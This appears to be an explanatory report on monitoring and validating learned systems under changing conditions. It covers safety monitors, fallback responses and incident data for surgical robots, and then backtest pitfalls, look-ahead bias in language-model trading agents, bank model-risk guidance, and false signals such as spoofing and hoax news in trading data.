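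A monitor that reads the robot's motion data would still work with blood on the camera lens. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) describes one that first identifies the surgical gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue, and then checks for errors typical of that gesture. Its AUROC was 0.81 on recordings of people stitching artificial material and 0.86 on a simulated robot moving a block.

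The warnings often came too late to prevent the error. On average, the monitor detected stitching errors 0.06 seconds after they began and block-task errors 1.7 seconds after they began, though the times varied widely. It gave advance warning of 44% of the stitching errors and 28% of the block-task errors. A simpler version that skipped the gesture step was faster but less accurate.

A detector can compute quickly and still be unusable during surgery. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) points out that one earlier detector needs only about seven milliseconds of computation but cannot run on live video, because it also uses images from after the moment it is checking. Another processes the whole video after the operation.

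### Finding out what has changed

An alarm is more useful if it also points to the cause. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run several monitors at once, each on a different part of the system. They tested the method on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera and on a small robot that floats over a table to imitate movement in space. Nobody has shown that it works as well in surgery.

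Each monitor uses a neural network that receives an older and a newer sample and guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess at random. The monitor keeps a running value M:

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

Here n is the number of guesses, S is the number of correct ones and e is about 2.718. M starts at 1. Each correct guess multiplies it by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54, so M needs at least 13 guesses to reach 100, the alarm level. With random guessing, M does not grow on average, a property that makes it a martingale. As with the sequential test for the sepsis score, the chance that M ever reaches 100 is at most 1% if nothing has changed.

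One monitor tracked the camera images and another tracked the system's output, such as the aircraft's estimated distance from the centre line. Camera noise set off the image monitor first, while a new airport set off the output monitor first. The correct alarm came after an average of 15 to 23 rounds, compared with 32 to 63 for an older martingale method, and there were no false alarms.

Knowing the cause led to better repairs. Camera noise raised the aircraft's average squared error from 0.17 to 0.89. Replacing the camera lowered it to 0.18, but retraining the model as if the airport had changed lowered it only to 0.43.

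Hindy and colleagues designed the method for gradual changes over repeated runs, and they note that a sudden danger needs an immediate response. In surgery, the method could show that an endoscope's image has degraded over several weeks. A monitor like the one from Huang and colleagues would still be needed to stop the robot during an operation.

### Lost images, faulty sensors and network delay

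A robot must not keep moving on old information. The gallbladder robot plans about two seconds of movement at a time, so if the video fails just after it makes a plan, it could carry out the rest without new images. At 30 images a second, images should arrive every 33 milliseconds, and a simple timer can cancel the plan if none arrives for 100 milliseconds. At 50 millimetres a second, the robot would move five millimetres in that time.

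The timer will not detect a camera that keeps sending the same picture, so each image needs a number and a time stamp from the camera itself. The software can also check for identical images, because random noise makes separately captured images differ slightly even when nothing moves.

Engineers can fit two position sensors to each joint and have the robot stop if the readings conflict. With three sensors, the robot can ignore a reading that differs from the other two and finish a delicate step. The software should also compare the commanded movement with the measured one. Many surgical instruments run on cables that stretch and stick, so this check should allow for small differences.

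In remote surgery, the network adds delay. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so 6,000 kilometres takes 30 milliseconds each way, and video compression and network equipment add more. If the round trip takes 200 milliseconds in total, a surgeon who needs half a second to respond stops the tool after 0.7 seconds. A tool moving at 50 millimetres a second travels 35 millimetres in that time. The force limits and the runtime monitor must therefore run at the patient's side.

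After a short break in the connection, delayed commands may all arrive at once. The robot should discard those that are too old and wait for the surgeon to take control again. A second surgeon has to be in the room with the patient in case the connection doesn't return.

### Interference with commands

An attacker could deliberately cause some of the same faults. The laboratory studies that Yasar and Alemzadeh review showed that interference with the network or the control software can delay, lose or alter the surgeon's commands, move the robot unexpectedly or make it stop responding. These experiments do not show that anyone has attacked a robot during an operation.

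Encryption and authentication protect commands on the network, and numbering the commands reveals any that are lost or repeated. These measures don't help if an attacker controls the software that creates the commands. One research group simulates how the robot would physically respond to each command. If the command would make the tool jump, the robot can reject it before moving. This worked better than fixed limits on the values inside the control software.

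The check belongs at the last stage before the motors, on a computer that the rest of the system cannot alter. It may still miss a slow deviation that looks like ordinary movement. An attacker could also interrupt an operation by repeatedly triggering protective stops. The surgical team needs a way to continue by hand.

### Freezing, withdrawing or holding on

The right way to stop depends on what the tool is doing. These are examples of reasonable first responses, which developers would have to test for each instrument and step.

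| Situation | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empty gripper, well away from tissue | Freeze | Any further movement adds risk |
| Open, empty gripper close to moving tissue | Withdraw slowly along the path it came by | Breathing may push the tissue against a frozen tool |
| Gripper holding tissue | Keep hold, but limit the force and follow the tissue | A rigid grip may tear it, and letting go may lose it |
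| Needle halfway through tissue | Hold the needle gently | Pulling it straight back may tear the tissue |
| Clip partly closed on an artery | Keep the clip in place and call the surgeon | Withdrawing may start a bleed |
| Electric cutting tool switched on | Cut the power, then stop moving | A still tool keeps burning |

Freezing the tool in place is safe only if the tissue is also still or is far enough away. Withdrawing is safe if the tool holds nothing, has not passed through tissue and has a clear path out. The path may have closed since the tool came in, so the force limit has to stay active on the way out. If the camera has failed, the robot cannot check the path and should move as little as possible.

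A robot that has lost its position sensors cannot retrace its path or follow tissue that moves as the patient breathes. For every row in the table, developers therefore need a simpler response that works without the failed part, such as switching off the motors so that a person can move the arm by hand.

### Handing over to the surgeon

All these responses only gain time until a surgeon takes over. *Mini-review on Human-centered Assurance in Robot-assisted Orthopedics and Neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how surgeons can oversee increasingly autonomous systems, although surgeons keep full legal and ethical responsibility for the result. So there is little direct evidence on how quickly or how well a surgeon can take over from a learned controller.

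Taking over from the robot is likely to be difficult for the surgeon. A robot that almost always succeeds gives the surgeon little reason to keep watching. When it fails, the surgeon has to work out which step it had reached, what each gripper is holding and which clips are secure. This is hardest when the scene is confusing, which is also when the robot is most likely to signal for help. The console's handles may not match the position of the instruments, so the instruments could jerk if they followed the handles immediately.

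Frequent false alarms make this worse because surgeons learn to dismiss them. An alarm can also distract someone at a dangerous moment. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019), an early test of surgical warnings with a few non-expert operators, lists conveying alerts safely and effectively among the unsolved problems.

Developers can measure how quickly surgeons take over from the robot by introducing faults without warning in a simulator. They should time how long a surgeon takes to make the right correction, not just to press the stop button. The slowest responses matter more than the average. If most surgeons need two seconds but one in 20 needs six, the robot must be able to hold the tissue safely for longer than six seconds. If 59 surgeons are tested and all take over within the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of surgeons who would be too slow is 5%. Repeated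 trials with the same few surgeons would be weaker evidence.

Asking the surgeon to approve each clip and cut keeps them involved and lets them check the anatomy before anything irreversible happens. But approval can become a habit, so the simulator tests should include some proposals the surgeon ought to reject.

### What incident reports show

The available data on how often people must step in when surgical robots fail come from robots that surgeons control directly. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons performed over 1.7 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of reports, instruments moved or acted unintentionally in 8.6%, and video problems occurred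 in 2.6%. Surgical teams had to restart the system in 3.1% of the reported events and switch to surgery without the robot in 7.3%.

These percentages are shares of reports, not of operations. There were fewer than 0.6 reports per 100 operations, but Alemzadeh and colleagues also cite studies by individual hospitals in which an average of 3% of operations had a malfunction. The hospitals may have counted minor faults that nobody had to report. The FDA's database also misses events, so the researchers treat their rates as lower bounds. The number of reports per operation roughly doubled in 2013 compared with the average for 2004–2011, but this rise is also hard to interpret because injuries and deaths per operation had been fairly stable since 2007.

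*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, shows the same problem with a newer device. TruDi is a navigation system, not a robot, that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the about three years TruDi was on the market before its maker added machine learning in 2021. The agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. By November 2025, these reports described injuries to at least 10 people, and most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position.

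Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent, a defendant in both cases, denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

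Reports about TruDi rose from about three a year to about 25, but we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would be about the same. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. Even a real increase in failures would not prove that the AI caused it, because other parts of the device, the surgeons or the patients may have changed too.

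A surgical robot should store its images, sensor readings, commands, alarms and software version, all with accurate times, so that investigators can find the cause of a mistake. Engineers can then run the same images through the controller again and check whether it repeats the mistake. To estimate a failure rate, the manufacturer also has to count every operation, including those without problems.

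### What the device standards require

ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019) is the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, reduce the risks and keep collecting information once the device is in use. The order of priority for reducing risks is safe design, then protective measures, then warnings and training. A gripper too weak to tear tissue is therefore better than a monitor that stops a strong one, and either is better than telling the surgeon to watch carefully.

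IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019 and amended in 2023, applies specifically to robotic surgical equipment. It builds on the general standard for electrical medical equipment, which requires a device to remain safe when any single part fails. IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report published in 2017, covers medical equipment with some autonomy. It separates generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an action, and offers guidance without setting requirements.

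A learned controller does not fit easily into this scheme, because it can cut the wrong tube even when every part works as designed. The standards do not specify how many operations a manufacturer must test, which anatomy to include or how much a patient may differ from those in the training data. ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of a harm to judge the risk from the possible consequences. A wrong cut then counts as a serious risk even if it never happened in testing.

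In their working draft *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues argue that current rules also give too little guidance on detecting and responding to drift in surgical AI. They want each type of technology to have its own performance standards, such as required response times for systems that guide surgeons and tests of failure detection for autonomous systems. Until regulators or standards bodies set limits for missed failures, false alarms and takeover time, each manufacturer has to choose and justify its own.

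## Testing a trading strategy against changing markets

Traders test a new program by simulating it on past market data, which they call a backtest. A firm can backtest a program on 20 years of stored prices in an afternoon, whereas the developers of a surgical robot have only a few operations to learn from. A good result is weak evidence that the program will make money next year, because markets change faster than diseases do, and because anyone who tries enough strategies will find one that would have made money by luck.

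### Why market patterns fade

Prices move mostly because of news that nobody could have predicted. According to *Week 10*, a set of slides for a finance course, a standard time-series model explains about 1% of the variation in returns. If forecasts and returns follow a normal distribution, such a model predicts the direction correctly about 53% of the time. Distinguishing that accuracy from chance typically takes about 940 daily forecasts, or almost four years, and the pattern may disappear in the meantime.

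Markets also change because other traders react to the same patterns. Suppose a share tends to rise by 1% on the day after good earnings news. Traders who know this buy as soon as the news appears, so the price rises at once and no gain is left for the next day. The traders have caused a concept shift by using the pattern. A fever, by contrast, remains a sign of sepsis however many hospitals look for it.

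In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2017) measured how fast this happens. They took 97 characteristics that 80 academic studies had linked to later share returns, such as a company's size or its recent price trend. For each one, they simulated a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares with the most favourable values. It also sells short the least favourable fifth, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls. In the periods the original studies covered, these portfolios' returns averaged 0.58% a month. Returns were 26% lower after those periods but before publication, and 58% lower after publication.

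Some of the original results were probably due to luck, so returns could have fallen even if nobody had traded on them. McLean and Pontiff estimate that luck explains a fall of at most 26%, because some traders may have known about a study before it was published. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publications. The fall was larger for patterns with high original returns and for shares that are cheap to trade, as one would expect if competition among traders were reducing the profit. Some profit remained at least until 2013, when the data ended. A firm that builds on a published pattern should expect to earn less than half of what the original study reported.

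### When similar strategies lose together

Strategies can also fail within days. Many funds are market-neutral: they buy some shares and short others of equal value, so that a rise or fall of the whole market cancels out. In August 2007, several of the most successful of these funds lost money at the same time. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of losses between 5% and 30% for the month to date. The heavy losses began on 7 and 8 August, when the market as a whole moved relatively little. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such day would practically never occur in the history of the universe, so the risk models were badly wrong.

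Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on credit investments. Its trades lowered the prices of shares it owned and raised the prices of those it had shorted. Other funds used similar models and held similar positions, so they lost money too. They then cut their positions, which moved prices further. Prices partly recovered on 10 August, but funds that had already sold missed some of the recovery. Borrowing made the losses worse. Competition had lowered profits for years, and funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up. A fund whose positions are worth eight times its capital loses 24% of that capital when the positions lose 3%.

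The two researchers had no access to the funds' records, so they inferred all this from hedge-fund databases and a simulated strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing stocks and shorts the best. They call their explanation tentative. In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined individual transactions and found signs that the selling had begun in July. From 8 August, market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, also seem to have withdrawn capital when the funds most needed someone to trade with.

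A backtest of one fund's strategy could not have revealed this danger, because past prices don't show who else holds the same positions. Spreading the money over several hundred shares did not help, because the other funds held the same shares.

Programs that share a language model could crowd together in the same way. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded 12 speculative cryptocurrencies with their users' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users could write their own strategy instructions, but the same model, Qwen3-235B, made the decisions in every account. As a group, the accounts showed no ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. A weakness in the shared model could affect thousands of accounts at once, even if their owners believe the accounts follow different strategies.

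### Building a sound backtest

A backtest should give the program only the information that was available at the time. Company accounts for December appear months later, so Khandani and Lo used annual accounts only after a gap of at least four months, and quarterly results only from the date they were reported. If an agency later revised a statistic, the backtest should use the original figure until the date of the revision.

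A backtest that trades on news needs each headline's publication time as well as its date. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a benchmark for trading agents built on language models, Wang (2026) tested a simple rule that buys a stock when a headline reports better results than expected or a higher forecast, and shorts it when a headline reports the opposite. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When he used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Matching by date let the rule trade on them at prices from before the news.

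Wang also checks for such leaks by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and running the test again. If this changes anything the program receives up to that day, information from the future has reached it. The check caught all 48 leaks he had planted, but only when the chosen days were ones on which the program made a decision. With fixed days, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

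The data must also include companies that later went bankrupt or left the exchange. Suppose 95 of 100 companies gain 10% and the other five become worthless. An investor with equal amounts in all 100 would earn 4.5%, but the return calculated from a database of only the survivors would be 10%. Choosing companies that are large today inflates returns in a similar way. The 56 large US companies in Wang's benchmark gained an average of 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, partly because he selected companies that are still large. He therefore also compares each of a program's choices with random choices from the same list.

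Trading costs decide whether a small edge is worth anything. Besides fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, a large order moves the price against the trader. A common estimate, which Wang uses, is

price impact = daily volatility · √(order size / average daily volume)

For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 0.01% of the daily volume moves the price by 0.02%, and an order for 1% of the volume moves it by 0.2%. If a strategy gains 0.2% before trading costs on a round trip of one purchase and one sale, and each trade also costs 0.05% in other charges, it keeps 0.06% with the small orders but loses 0.3% with the large ones, so a backtest applies only to a stated amount of money.

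Chronological order matters when splitting data into training and test sets. If an analyst assigns days at random, the model may train on Monday and Wednesday and then predict Tuesday. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that a model that looks strong under random splits can do much worse when the test follows the order of events. Walk-forward testing preserves that order. For example, the analyst trains on 2016 to 2019 and tests on 2020, then trains on 2017 to 2020 and tests on 2021, and so on.

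Training and test data can overlap even when they are split by date. If a model predicts the return over the next 20 trading days, a training example from late December 2019 contains prices from January 2020, which belong to the test. The analyst should leave a gap at least as long as the forecast period, in this case by ending the training data in November.

The test periods should include times of stress. Wang uses a crash in 2020 (the index fund fell by a third within 23 trading days), a slow decline in 2022 and a rising market in 2026. A market-neutral fund also needs periods in which its own kind of strategy did badly, such as the first days of August 2007, which would be missed if periods were chosen by the index alone. The fund can also test invented cases, such as a week in which trading costs triple and a competitor sells the same portfolio. Real price history gives little idea of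 how the program would respond to false news or fake orders aimed at it.

### How luck produces a good backtest

Even a flawless simulation can mislead if it was chosen because it had the best result of many. The usual measure of a strategy's performance is the Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of this excess return. For example, a strategy with 10% annual volatility and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 earns on average 10 percentage points a year more than safe government debt.

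A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured annual Sharpe ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. With q returns a year, the average return has a standard error of σ/√(q · y), where σ is the volatility of a single return. Dividing by σ and multiplying by √q to get an annual figure leaves 1/√y, or about 0.45 for five years of data. Because q cancels, using more frequent returns does not reduce this variation.

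Now suppose a researcher tries N independent worthless strategies and keeps the best. The chance that all N results stay below x is Φ(x√y)^N, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and this chance shrinks quickly as N grows. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the average result of the best one:

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (1/√y) · [(1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N · e))]

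Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 45 tries, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.01 and 2.40, so the bracket is 0.423 · 2.01 + 0.577 · 2.40, or about 2.24. Dividing by √5 gives 1.00. A researcher who tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of data should therefore expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of 1.

Solving the formula for y gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years of data needed to keep the expected best result of worthless strategies from exceeding a chosen level. The last column of the table uses a level of 1.

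| Independent tries | Expected best, 1 year of data | Expected best, 5 years of data | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 years |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 years |

Bailey and colleagues write that more than 45 tries on five years of data are almost guaranteed to produce a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. That claim is too strong, because 1 is the average Sharpe ratio of the best of 45 tries. The chance that the best exceeds 1 is about 44%, and it rises to 95% only after about 235 tries. A backtest that meets the minimum length can still be the product of luck.

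Researchers can easily reach such numbers without noticing. One popular rule is to own a share whenever its average price over a short period is above its average over a longer one. Choosing the two periods from 20 possible lengths gives 190 versions. Many trade almost identically, so they count as far fewer than 190 independent tries, but the researcher may add more by varying the shares, the stop-loss and the position sizes.

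Data held back for a final test can be used only once. If the strategy fails and the researcher changes it and tests it again on the same data, those data become part of the search for a strategy that works. The surest protection is to wait for new data. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results over the following six months, whatever they were.

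A strategy that did well in a backtest only by luck may lose money. Bailey and colleagues found that such a strategy has a negative expected return in markets with memory, for example where unusual gains tend to reverse.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A firm can instead correct the result for the size of the search. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare the measured ratio with the best that luck would be expected to produce:

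DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − g · SR + (k − 1)/4 · SR²)]

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, such as a day, and T is the number of returns. SR₀ is the best ratio expected among the worthless tries, which the analyst calculates from the number of tries and how much their results differ. The denominator corrects for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The skewness g is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis k is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common.

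A strategy might have an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns. If it was the only strategy the researcher tried, SR₀ is zero and the formula gives 99.96%. If it was the best of 45, SR₀ is 1.00 in annual terms and the result falls to 87%, below the usual standard of 95%. If the returns also include occasional crashes, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, the result falls further, to 83%.

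The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a strategy no better than the benchmark SR₀ would have produced a lower result. The course text *Backtesting and Validation* interprets it as the probability that the strategy reflects real skill, but that probability also depends on how common good strategies are among those the firm tries.

The correction requires a full count of all tries, including those that colleagues abandoned, and an estimate of how many were independent. It assumes that returns are roughly independent from one period to the next and that the future resembles the sample. It can't detect a crash that hasn't happened yet, so a strategy that earns a little on most days but occasionally loses a lot will look excellent, with harmless skewness, until its first large loss. The formula also doesn't correct for leaked news, missing bankruptcies or underestimated costs.

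### Language models trained on the answers

Ordinary price models start with no knowledge of history, so an analyst controls what they learn. A language model, however, has already been trained on much of the web, including articles about which shares rose and why. If a firm tests a model from 2025 on the 2020 market, the model may already have learned what happened. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls this parametric look-ahead bias, because the information is in the model's parameters and can't be found by checking the input data.

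Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without supplying any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

Several studies compare trading results before and after the cutoff. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The market rose by almost the same amount in the two test periods, 13.8% in mid-2021 and 13.4% in late 2024. The agents' total returns were 50–72% lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51–62% lower. When the researchers changed the news, prices and indicators the agents received, 69–82% of the predictions stayed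 the same. This is consistent with recall, although an agent that recommends buying almost everything would also rarely change its predictions.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) used a similar design with five large technology shares. The table shows the returns minus those from holding the shares, in percentage points.

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
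| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, training data to January 2020 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The three ordinary language models lost most or all of their advantage after 2021, while the model with an earlier cutoff, for which both periods were new, did not. But random trading, which doesn't rely on memory, also did 10 points worse in the second period. The test covered only five shares and two half-years, so part of the decline could come from differences between the periods.

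Hiding names and dates is only a partial remedy. *MemTrial* (2026) tested how language models divide money between asset classes. With the dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split by a risk-adjusted 0.13 percentage points a month before its training cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points afterwards. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test that can detect reliance on memory but doesn't remove it. The analyst asks the model to recall each outcome without giving it any data, then checks whether its forecasts are more accurate for the outcomes it recalls better. If they are, memory probably explains some of the accuracy.

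Other researchers try to remove the memory. Li, Wang and Ma run the model twice at each step, once with the market data and once with a prompt designed to bring out what it remembers, and subtract part of the second output from the first. Across 11 models, this raised the correlation between the rankings in 2010–2020 and in 2025 from 0.78 to 0.85, a modest gain. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year, using only text from before it. This prevents the problem if the texts are dated correctly, but a firm can't apply it to a commercial model that someone else has trained.

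### Results after the cutoff

Testing only on data from after the cutoff avoids the contamination but leaves little data. With one year of returns, the 95% interval for a Sharpe ratio extends about 2 above and below the estimate. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs roughly four years of returns before its measured ratio is typically statistically distinguishable from zero, and by then the firm will have replaced the model and will have to start testing again.

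In his benchmark, Wang made short test periods more informative by running the agents repeatedly and breaking down the sources of their returns. He ran six models 91 times in total. No run had a significant alpha, the part of a return left after subtracting what the program earned from general market movements and well-known styles of investing. In the median run, those two sources explained 78% of the return. The agents' choices did no better than random shares from the same sector on the same day, and in tests with two of the models, the agents earned just as much without headlines. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random sampling ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a ranking based on one run per model would be mostly noise. Even the runs covering 2020 and 2022, which the models could have remembered, had no significant alpha.

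Live trials avoid look-ahead altogether, because the outcome has not happened yet when the program decides. Most are very short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran for 50 days, and the trial in *When Agents Trade* (2025) had run for two months when its organisers described it. With 50 trading days, the 95% interval for an annual Sharpe ratio is the estimate plus or minus 4.4, so even an outstanding strategy would be hard to tell from a worthless one. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) covers 102 trading days, which narrows the interval to plus or minus 3.1. It used a paper account, in which a broker simulates trades at live prices, so it does not show how the orders would have moved the market.

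A live trial's return may also have little to do with the language model. In *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper-trading account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language model's advice, and its largest fall from a peak was bigger than the fund's.

Testing a strategy on more accounts does not make up for testing it over a short period. The 3,505 cryptocurrency accounts all traded through the same 21 days. A successor system ran from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. It lost money and did worse than its benchmark of ordinary retail traders.

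### Independent validation in US banks

The person who built a strategy is badly placed to judge it, because they have a stake in its success and may have forgotten how many versions failed. US banking regulators address this in SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. Its central idea is effective challenge, a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get a model changed.

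For a trading model, such a reviewer should ask for the record of all tries, rebuild the backtest from the original data and look for leaks from the future. The guidance leaves the choice of methods to the bank but describes several kinds of evidence:

- Out-of-time testing, which is part of model development, uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. For a language model, that period has to begin after the training cutoff.
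- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. A bank can compare predicted price moves with actual ones, and the costs assumed in the backtest with those it paid.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

Profits alone are slow to show whether a strategy has stopped working. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about 39% of months, while one that has stopped working still makes money in half of them. Forecast errors and trading costs provide far more data, because every trade adds an observation. The guidance also advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. In August 2007, many firms shared methods, so a review within one bank would have found only part of the problem.

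Banks normally validate a model before first use, but the guidance accepts use before validation in urgent cases, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover independent hedge funds or trading firms, because the agencies wrote it for the banks they supervise.

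The guidance applies to conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly evolving. A bank that lets a language model choose trades therefore has to decide for itself how to validate the model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on how banks use such systems.

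## False signals and manipulation in trading data

People who try to mislead trading programs are a normal part of live markets, but backtests rarely prepare a program for them. Anyone with a brokerage account can change the order book by placing an order, whereas an outsider would have to break into a hospital's computers to change a patient's record. As Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, that order quickly reaches every program that reads the book.

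Misleading other traders can also be profitable. According to an article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), the people behind a fake report about the company Farmland Partners took short positions before they published it. Broken equipment also produces false signals by accident. A firm needs different checks for faulty data, fake orders, false news and tampering by its own staff.

### Stale feeds, wrong prices and clocks out of step

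A stale feed keeps showing the last price after the connection has failed. Exchanges usually number their messages, so a gap in the numbers shows that some were lost. The program can also set a limit on the time since the last update. If updates for a busy share arrived at random, averaging 20 a second, the chance of a full second without one would be about 1 in 500 million. Real updates come in bursts, so the limit has to be longer than this figure suggests.

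A misplaced decimal point may produce a wrong price, such as €5 for a share that costs €50. The program can compare each price with the previous one and with the price on another exchange. If a price looks suspicious, the program should wait until a second source confirms it. Discarding every large change would make the program ignore a real crash.

Unsynchronized clocks put events in the wrong order. Suppose the same price change reaches two exchanges at once, but the first exchange's clock is five milliseconds behind. In the stored data, the price seems to change on the first exchange before the second, and a model may learn to trade on a pattern that doesn't exist. The firm can record its own arrival time for each message and compare it with the exchange's time stamp. A sudden change in the apparent travel time, or a message that seems to arrive before the exchange sent it, reveals a clock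 error.

### Spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they lead to trades, so that supply or demand looks larger than it is. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned it in US futures markets. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the first criminal conviction under the ban. Michael Coscia's program placed both small and large orders. On one exchange, about 36% of the small orders led to trades, but fewer than 0.1% of the large ones did. The court found the law clear enough because it applies only to traders who intend to cancel when they place the order, not to those who cancel because the price has moved.

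A spoofed order passes every check for faulty data because the exchange did receive it. Honest traders also cancel many orders, so a cancellation alone does not identify a spoofer. The court could infer Coscia's intention from a long record of orders and from witnesses, but a trading program may have only milliseconds to decide whether an order is genuine.

### Two false reports that moved the market

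On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Shine's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones* reports that the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by 1% in the two minutes after 1:08 pm and had recovered by 1:18. The Trade reports a four-minute recovery. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that companies in the S&P 500 index briefly lost $136 billion in value.

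The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* reports that some news-reading software already took a source's reputation into account. This didn't help, because the hoax tweet came from the agency's real account. Comparing two channels would have worked better. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the message never appeared on AP's own news wire.

The false report of 7 April 2025 was harder to check. US shares were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs when posts on X claimed he was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traces the claim to one person's apparent misreading of a comment by Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump. An account with more than 850,000 followers repeated it, analysts discussed it on CNBC, and Reuters then published a headline citing CNBC, according to NPR's *How a false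 X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion dollar* (2025).

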